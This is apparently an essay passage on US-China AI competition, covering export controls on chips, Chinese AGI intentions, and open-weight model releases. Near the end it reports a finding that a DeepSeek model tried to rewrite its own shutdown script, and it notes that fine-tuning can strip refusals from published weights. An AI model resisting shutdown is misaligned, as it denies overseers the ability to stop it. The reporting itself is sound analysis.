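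In 2026 China's leaders gave AI more prominence without committing to superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Liu reads as cautious wording from a government that has not settled on an approach. In July President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) described the speech as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI.

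In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), Xi compares AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China's main economic planning agency has made the same comparison in the *People's Daily*. But Xi also asks, "How to get along with thinking machines?", a question that does not arise with a steam engine. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper on AI policy, finds that Chinese policy treats AI as a tool for modernisation and social stability, and ties it closely to development plans rather than to speculation about human survival. That fits most of the documents, but Xi's question suggests that Chinese leaders may be thinking about more than productivity.

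### Whether the government wants superintelligence first

Governments can plan in secret, so how they use money and chips is better evidence than their public plans. Liu considers centralising China's computing power necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI at scale, and reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. American companies, meanwhile, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Liu quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Chan attributes this to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities, so it is hard to tell what Beijing would choose if Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted.

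Liu also compares Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory that has raised about $2 billion, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This probably overstates the difference between the two countries, since a company as large as Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite a much larger sum, 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, as a sign of the Chinese government's interest. The state-owned Bank of China announced in January 2025 that it would provide this support over five years. That is roughly $28 billion a year for a whole industry, which is a lot of money but does not look like a crash programme compared with American spending.

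Chinese laboratories are close enough to compete if the government decides to race. The performance gap that Abiri describes had narrowed to 2 percent by February 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. A small gap is better evidence of capacity than of intent, because a company that only wants customers also has to stay close to the best product on the market.

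Safety rules are equally hard to interpret. China requires security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, which is more than American federal law requires. A government-backed safety framework from 2024, revised in 2025, lists loss of control among the risks, but it does not bind companies. A government in a desperate race might drop its safety rules, but it could also keep them, because they mostly cover what the public sees and would do little to slow a closed state project.

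### Evidence of a wider ambition

The clearest evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. But companies can pursue AGI without it being national policy, as OpenAI did for years before AGI became a serious concern in Washington. Still, the Chinese state has strong means of directing its companies, so their research could become the basis of a national project quite quickly.

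Chinese officials also talk about general AI more than they used to. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called on officials to attach importance to developing it, and the interest recurs in the 2026 five-year plan. Translation may exaggerate this interest. Liu notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application rather than a machine that replaces human thinking.

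The same caution applies to a statement China's foreign ministry made in September 2026. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence". Trump's order had made the phrase a name for AI of any kind. If Chinese diplomats adopt it too, official references to superintelligence will rise sharply for reasons unrelated to any change in China's plans.

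Amadori and colleagues also cite reports that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets or be detained as bargaining chips. This shows that Beijing values these people, but it would also do so in an ordinary trade war. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

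The lack of visible signs of a secret Chinese programme is reassuring only to the extent that foreign intelligence agencies would be likely to notice one. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is running such a programme, and a 75 percent chance that the agencies would notice it if so. If they have noticed nothing, the official should lower the estimate to about 14 percent (0.10 out of 0.70). If they would notice only a quarter of such programmes, the estimate should fall only to 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two officials who disagree about the chance of detection could reasonably draw quite different conclusions from the same lack of evidence.

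Someone looking only for giant data centres could also miss a Chinese AGI programme that took a different technical approach. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that enlarging language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If their view guided a Chinese programme, much of the work might look like robotics. But such a programme would also be less of an immediate threat if the American companies are right about how to build AGI.

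### Whether China would use it to dominate

The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026) reports a speech in which Xi said that no single country should control AI and called for openness. The speech is weak evidence of what China would do with a decisive lead, because the leader of a country that is behind has good reason to oppose a monopoly. By contrast, dominance is official policy in Washington, but China's government could also want it without announcing it.

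Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice". Analysts quoted in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) link the phrase to a long-standing Chinese account of how the country suffered by falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. In Grieco's terms, this is the language of a defensive positionalist, a state that fears others will pull ahead. Such a state may accept parity, but it may also react strongly if a rival announces that it intends to win.

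China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship at home is a reason to fear how it would treat people under its control, but it doesn't show that China would try to control more people. Nobody, perhaps not even China's own leaders, knows what they would do with a power that no government has ever had. The same uncertainty applies to an American president, which is why Katzke and Futerman worry about the winner's own institutions.

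A Chinese lead could also matter without a race to superintelligence. In a passage Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China might put more talent and money into military uses and could then use its large industrial base to take a commanding lead. On this view, adopting AI is itself a route to power, so evidence that China cares more about factories than about AGI is not reassuring. But the remedy would be faster American adoption and better military procurement. A faster race to superintelligence would help only if superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, and *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

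### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter published in 2026, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues against the narrative of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In passages that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he argues that the stronger versions of this narrative circulate almost only in the West and do not match how people in China describe AI. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between US companies.

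Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter accepts that AI might at some point speed up AI research so much that the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. It therefore disagrees with Aschenbrenner more about what China is doing than about what the technology might do.

The argument grew out of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. Writing in November 2017, four months after China published its plan, they cited China's goal of global leadership as one of the real changes behind the rhetoric. This is compatible with the later chapter, because a country can want to lead in AI without trying to reach superintelligence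 first.

The history of American policy gives the argument some support. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern about what China might do if it reached AGI first. Liu quotes Graham Webster of Stanford, who sees AGI as a "heroic narrative" in the United States and finds most Chinese discussion less messianic. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the contest with China is not a race and that a race would not be worth running anyway.

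Still, the story could be true wherever it came from. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case depends more on the evidence about Chinese behaviour, which is about the present. Someone can accept that China was not racing in 2026 and still expect it to mobilise later, which is what Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness*.

Western observers have also made the opposite mistake and overestimated Chinese AI progress. For this reason, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any American government AGI project devote substantial intelligence resources to finding out what China is doing. The paper is about how to run such a project safely, so its readers would include people who have already decided to build one.

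### How the story could make itself true

A mistaken belief that China is racing to superintelligence can start a real race. American officials who hold it speed up their own programmes and restrict China's access to technology. Chinese officials notice and have to judge what the Americans intend. If they conclude that the United States is building a decisive weapon, they have a reason to build one too. If they do, American officials have the evidence of a race that they lacked at the start.

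Chinese officials could easily have found evidence that the United States was racing China to advanced AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 the news site Axios reported that officials close to Biden had privately described every move on AI as an effort to keep China from getting there first. By then a commission of Congress had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and within months the Trump administration was calling for global dominance in AI. A careful analyst in Beijing might find exceptions, such as the later loosening of some chip controls, or the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan's description of imminent AGI as "a distraction". But analysts who advise governments on threats tend not to give rivals the benefit of the doubt.

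In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, words alone could change the outcome. In one version, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 9, racing against a racing rival 1 and holding back alone 0. A Chinese leader who sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will hold back expects 6 from restraint and 5.8 from racing, and so holds back. If American speeches lower that estimate to 40 percent, the leader expects 4 from restraint and 4.2 from racing, and so China races, even if the United States has built nothing new and neither country values the outcomes differently.

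Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar process already under way in trade, a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait. This is escalation, but not yet a race to superintelligence. China would try to make its own chips in response to export controls even if neither country were thinking about AGI.

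For the prophecy to come true, Chinese leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence is possible and decisive. American rhetoric might persuade them, but so might progress in their own laboratories or an astonishing result from an American model. Toning down the rhetoric would therefore remove only one cause of a race. This limits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, but it is hardly a reason to intensify the rhetoric.

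Ó hÉigeartaigh sees another danger in how people in both countries disagree about what is at stake. Some expect superintelligence to decide the future, while others see AI as an important but normal technology in which their country should stay competitive. Both groups might support the same subsidies and data centres, so an observer abroad cannot tell which belief is behind them and will be tempted to assume the worse one.

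### How to tell the two kinds of competition apart

A new data centre could serve either a race to superintelligence or a push for sales and adoption, so better evidence would be something a country would do for one purpose but avoid for the other. The clearest sign of a race would be a government taking large numbers of chips from paying customers and giving them to one closed project, since this would hurt both sales and adoption.

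| | Race to superintelligence | Competition in products and adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | The state concentrates them in a few closed projects | Many companies use them to serve customers |
| Best models | Developers keep them secret and use them to speed up AI research | Companies sell or publish them soon after training |
| Leading researchers | They stop publishing and move to closed sites | They publish, change jobs and start companies |
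| Official measure of success | Progress towards automating AI research | Sales, users and the share of firms that use AI |

By these signs, what is publicly known about China fits competition in products and adoption better than a race to superintelligence. Its government sets adoption targets and has not centralised computing power, and its laboratories publish many of their best models. The main exception is the travel warnings, which are ambiguous. Some American companies fit a race to superintelligence rather well. OpenAI and Meta have named superintelligence as a goal, although they also sell products to as many people as they can.

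Outsiders could watch for a change. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests tracking how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips smugglers bring in, and what the most important researchers and organisations are doing. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that electricity use and the movements of researchers would reveal an American project to China. If that is right, the same signs should reveal a Chinese project to the United States.

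However, detecting a race would take time, and the risk of waiting for evidence depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China secretly starts a programme that advances twice as fast as the American companies do. The lead shrinks to three months if American intelligence takes three months to notice, and disappears if it takes six. Waiting for evidence of a race is therefore reasonable for someone who trusts the intelligence agencies to notice early, but anyone who thinks a three-month lead could be decisive will be reluctant to wait at all.

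## Selling chips and spreading AI abroad

If American intelligence found that China was racing to build superintelligence, the government's most obvious response would be to withhold chips. Since 2022 it has banned sales of the best chips to China, allowed weaker ones, banned those too, and then allowed much stronger ones. Officials nearly always said they were protecting America's lead.

The debate is hard to follow partly because people use "diffusion" to mean three different things. One is adoption at home, as when an American hospital starts using AI to read scans. Another is sales abroad, as when a data centre in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips. The third is proliferation, which would also occur if a Chinese laboratory rented those chips to train a model that can help design pathogens. Someone can easily want more adoption at home and less proliferation, and most of the argument is about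 sales abroad.

### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that adoption matters most. In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that countries gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, much more by spreading them through their own economies than by inventing them first. Ding disputes the older view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the early profits.

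The evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy because American firms in many trades adopted machine tools and standardised parts. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them, since Japanese companies had captured much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan didn't, and Ding argues this was because American businesses were quicker to put computers to use. In both cases the United States had trained more ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to a particular factory or office.

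If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters little, because rivals copy inventions fairly soon while economies take decades to reorganise around them. A government that accepted Ding's argument would put more money into technical colleges than into beating China to the next model. It would also worry more about China's adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 than about a secret superintelligence project. Ding has argued elsewhere, however, that China is worse at adopting technology than at inventing it.

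Ding's historical cases all involve machines that people had to learn to use. AI systems that can do an engineer's work might spread much faster, and the shortage of trained people that held back earlier technologies might matter less. The theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it is a weak reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive military advantage within a few years. People who fear a catastrophe may still welcome the theory, because it gives even a very competitive government a reason not to rush.

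Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, also ranks adoption above frontier capability, but means adoption around the world. Kennedy argues that power goes to the country whose AI products other countries build into their businesses and governments. If American companies supplied half the world while American hospitals and factories barely used AI, the United States would be winning by Kennedy's measure but not by Ding's, which looks at adoption at home.

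### The first chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it intended to grant few such licences. Officials said China used such chips for advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. A month earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

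The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling. In October 2023 officials dropped the connection-speed test and set the main limit at a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, for Chinese customers. The H20 is poor for training large models, but it has fast memory and is good at running finished ones.

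### The Framework for AI Diffusion

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts it, American policy had until then drawn a simple line around China and a small handful of other countries. The new rule set limits for most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives them in numbers of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use for AI:

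| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone in 18 close allies | None |
| Small orders elsewhere, outside adversary countries | About 1,700 GPUs, with no licence |
| Other countries | About 50,000 GPUs per country |
| Other countries whose governments sign a security agreement | About 100,000 GPUs |
| Approved companies based in those countries | About 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| China, Russia and other adversaries | Existing bans continue |

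Approved companies from the United States and its close allies could also put up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country outside the allied group. A company with two million GPUs could place 140,000 there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the limit for small orders was a total processing performance of 26.9 million, or about 1,700 chips as powerful as the H200.

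The Framework would also have created the first export controls on model weights (a model's trained parameters), as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes. The controls would have applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers would also have had to protect those weights from theft. Open-weight models were exempt, so a company could have openly published weights that it could not have sent privately to an untrusted buyer.

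Officials gave reasons based on both framings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence assessments that AI could support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cites a 2018 law under which national security requires American technological leadership. The White House wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and make sure "the world's AI runs on American rails".

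The security standards for model weights make sense to anyone who fears a catastrophe, because a stolen model can help a terrorist whichever country built it. The country tiers have more to do with relative position. They set a chip limit for Poland but not for Norway, though an AI system could escape its developers' control as easily in either country.

The Framework also aimed to stop adversaries from training advanced systems while still letting them use AI in ordinary businesses, from telecommunications to banking. If Ding is right, those ordinary uses matter more to a country's long-run power than training does. The Framework would then have slowed China's development of frontier systems but left it able to use AI where it matters more.

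Critics doubted the tiers would work. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that they would create a two-tier world and might achieve the opposite of what officials intended. For instance, a government that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to try Chinese ones. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) supported the Framework's security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. But it acknowledged that the Framework's complexity worried America's partners.

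### Withdrawal and the export programme

The Trump administration withdrew the Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau kept the controls on China and issued guidance on smuggling, the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, and the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

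These objections were mostly that the Framework was a bad way to help America lead. The withdrawal also ended the new protections for model weights, though the announcement gave no separate reason for dropping them. The bureau promised a replacement, but fourteen months later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

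In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular foreign markets, covering chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The program is meant to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

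The Framework would have rationed chips among countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration treats these countries as customers, and in July 2026 it loosened controls on the Emirates to make Nvidia chips easier to export there. Both administrations wanted the world to use American AI. Biden's officials thought that limiting supply would make other governments accept American security conditions, while Trump's officials feared that those governments would buy from China instead.

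### Selling to China itself

The disagreement is sharper when the customer is the rival. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

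On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. He said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers without harming national security. A rule the following month allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a performance score below 21,000. The rule covers the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

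Supporters and opponents of selling chips to China can both hold the relative-advantage framing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the opponents' approach, in its purest form, a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI technology within a small club of American allies. Its supporters reason that the fewer chips China has, the less AI training it can do. Supporters of sales reply that Chinese programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, that the revenue pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and that Huawei will improve more slowly with fewer customers.

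Much of this depends on whether an American chip sold in China replaces a Chinese one or adds to the supply. If Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, buyers will use every chip they can get from either country, and each sale increases China's total computing power. If the factories have spare capacity, an American chip takes a sale from Huawei and may weaken the company. Two officials who both want the largest possible American lead could disagree about H200 sales for this reason alone.

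China's government also influences whether these sales happen. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Kessler's department was not the main obstacle. He had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

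Beijing had blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, but in August it began to let in limited numbers, case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply the electricity to run them.

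This is a problem for the dependence argument. A seller gains leverage over a customer only if it might cut off supplies, and a customer that foresees a cutoff has a reason not to become dependent. Beijing saw this risk recently when the United States halted sales of H20 chips.

### The position in late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, which the older controls on physical exports did not prevent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users. Chinese companies also need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power. Sellers need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,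 Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

Eighteen months earlier, the same department had withdrawn the Framework, partly because placing countries in a second tier insulted them. The department now has a short list of countries that face extra conditions.

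The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The licences for legal sales also had problems. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the department cleared a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company to assemble H200 servers.

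Neither framing explains all these decisions, which look more like those of an administration that treats chips as valuable goods in a wider negotiation. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its main list of restricted buyers since the previous October. Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 names, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". An official who thought chips would decide the balance of power, or might lead to a catastrophe, would be reluctant to trade them for magnets.

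### Amodei's argument for denial on both grounds

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that withholding chips protects democracies from China and also makes a catastrophe less likely. The essay came out on 26 January, seven weeks after the H200 decision (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million AI workers more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks something like it could exist within one or two years. Like Aschenbrenner, he fears that an autocracy with such a system could rule permanently and dominate even nuclear-armed countries, and that an intelligence explosion could make whoever is ahead impossible to catch. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger of this kind, ahead of democratic governments that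 use AI against their own citizens, autocracies that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

In his view, chips and chipmaking tools are the tightest bottleneck, and China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. Someone will probably build the geniuses during those years. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to sell China chips in order to spread American technology. He compares the idea to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

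The essay also treats loss of control as a real danger, and Amodei admits that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. In January 2026 he thought a substantial slowdown was impossible, because autocracies would keep going and nobody could enforce a deal. He argues that denying them chips eases the tension by delaying them a few years, which democracies can "spend" on safety and still finish comfortably first. In his account, laws would have to stop companies within democracies from racing each other.

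Amodei makes the same argument for a lead as Aschenbrenner, but he would gain that lead by slowing the rival down as well as by moving fast.

How large a buffer could chip controls provide? A reader's comment under a repost of the essay cites estimates by the research group Epoch that the computing power behind the largest models grows four to five times a year, and that better algorithms make computing about three times as effective each year. Suppose China would reach some dangerous capability in three years without controls, with its computing power growing 4.5 times a year. Slower growth would delay it as follows:

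| Yearly growth in China's computing power | Growth including better algorithms | Time to reach the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 13.5 times | 3 years | None |
| 3 times | 9 times | 3.6 years | About 7 months |
| 2 times | 6 times | 4.4 years | About 16 months |
| No growth | 3 times | 7.1 years | About 4 years |

A delay of "a few years" therefore requires controls that nearly stop the growth of China's computing power. The real delay could be longer than in the table, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. It could be shorter if Chinese developers copy American algorithms.

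Amodei concedes in a footnote that the delay cannot last, since China will eventually make its own chips. He would refuse to sell China American chips even if powerful AI were much further off, because he thinks it is determined to build its own industry whatever America does, and sales would only help it in the meantime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win*, which argues for exporting complete American systems, describes China's huge push for self-sufficiency as a response to the controls. Both accounts are partly right. China had already set targets for making its own chips by 2015, but losing access to American chips gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy domestic ones.

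The same commenter asks why Amodei is so confident that no government would agree to slow down when he warns against confident predictions that AI will turn on people. Like Katzke and Futerman, the commenter thinks large training projects would be hard to hide. The objection is somewhat persuasive because Amodei's policy already assumes governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China.

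Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely with one another, deny them to adversaries and set common safety rules. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally every country eventually would. The coalition resembles the Framework's tiers, but its conditions cover safety and repression as well as chips. Amodei also supports two bills in Congress: MATCH, which would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment, and OVERWATCH, which would let Congress review chip sales to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would benefit commercially from these policies, just as Nvidia benefits from chip sales.

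### Would denial make a catastrophe less likely?

Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe, and not at all about who leads, could still come down on either side.

One argument for denying chips to China is that a larger lead allows more time for testing. Denial would also leave fewer countries and companies able to build the most dangerous systems, and an agreement among three builders is easier to negotiate and check than one among ten. The same reasoning applies to sales outside China. Amodei urges caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections, because a government could seize them.

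The first argument against denying China chips is that, like American talk of dominance, it may persuade China's leaders that the United States is trying to defeat them, which would make a safety agreement harder to reach. Denial may also remove a way to enforce one. While Chinese companies depend on chips from the United States and its allies, suppliers could count those chips, attach conditions to them or cut them off if China broke a deal. Once China makes enough of its own, foreign inspectors would need its permission.

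Whether withholding chips is safer than selling them depends on whether the leader's buffer lowers the risk by more than the lost chance of a safety agreement raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and an agreement would lower it to 5 percent. If the United States sells chips, the chance of an agreement is 25 percent, and the total risk is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 30 = 23.75 percent. If it withholds them, the chance of an agreement falls to 10 percent, but the leader gains a buffer. If the leader uses the buffer to cut the risk of the race to 20 percent, the total is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 percent, and withholding is safer. If the leader uses it to keep racing, the total is 27.5 percent, and selling is safer. With these numbers, withholding is safer only if the buffer brings the risk of the race below about 26 percent.

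A government that denies China chips but refuses to restrain its own companies is therefore hard to defend on absolute-harm grounds, because it strains diplomatic relations without improving safety. Amodei recognises this and complains that American policymakers have largely rejected both halves of his plan.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Amodei credits the controls with a major part of America's lead and says in a footnote to the January essay that they "appear to mostly just work". Some of the best evidence comes from the Chinese companies the controls were meant to hinder. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese companies would also have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them in Malaysia if domestic ones were as good and as plentiful.

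However, smugglers seem to get many chips past the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. This is 20 times what the Framework would have allowed a middle-tier country, and about as many as 10 Chinese companies could buy legally if each had a licence for 100,000 H200s. Newer chips use more power, so the true number may be lower.

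Enforcement has been uneven too. In July 2026 the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga criticized official guidance that he read as letting Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered only that companies without a licence should report themselves.

The performance of Chinese models is harder to interpret. The gap between American and Chinese systems narrowed while the controls were in force, so opponents can say that the controls failed. But Chinese developers did much of that work on American chips they had stockpiled, smuggled, rented or bought legally, so their progress doesn't show that they could manage without American chips. Nobody knows how small the gap would be if they had been able to buy chips freely.

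James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived, which supports the claim that denying China foreign chips pushes it to develop its own supply. But the American government had barred the best foreign chips and the Chinese government had blocked many of the rest, so the domestic chips' market share is weak evidence of their quality. Beijing may have kept most H200s out of the mainland because it considers its own chips good enough, or because it will accept slower AI progress for a few years to protect its manufacturers.

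The November 2026 rule may give better evidence, because it removes a large source of Chinese laboratories' computing power on a known date. Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, and SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business. It expects Chinese laboratories to move training to the mainland and run finished models overseas. If their next models fall well behind, computing power was holding them back. If they keep pace, either Chinese chips are better than most Americans think or many Nvidia chips are still getting past the controls.

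## Releasing open-weight models

Chip controls can make it harder for a rival to train a frontier model, but they don't stop anyone from downloading a finished one whose weights are public. A company that publishes a model's weights makes the same system available to hospitals, foreign armies and criminal gangs, and it can't take the system back.

A developer can switch off a hosted model for all its users. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. If it had already published the weights, people could have kept running their own copies.

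Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that host models add filters to catch some of what gets through. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of doing this to one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

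ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has to supply their own guardrails.

Both framings give reasons to oppose publishing weights, and both also give reasons to support it.

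### What a rival gains from a published model

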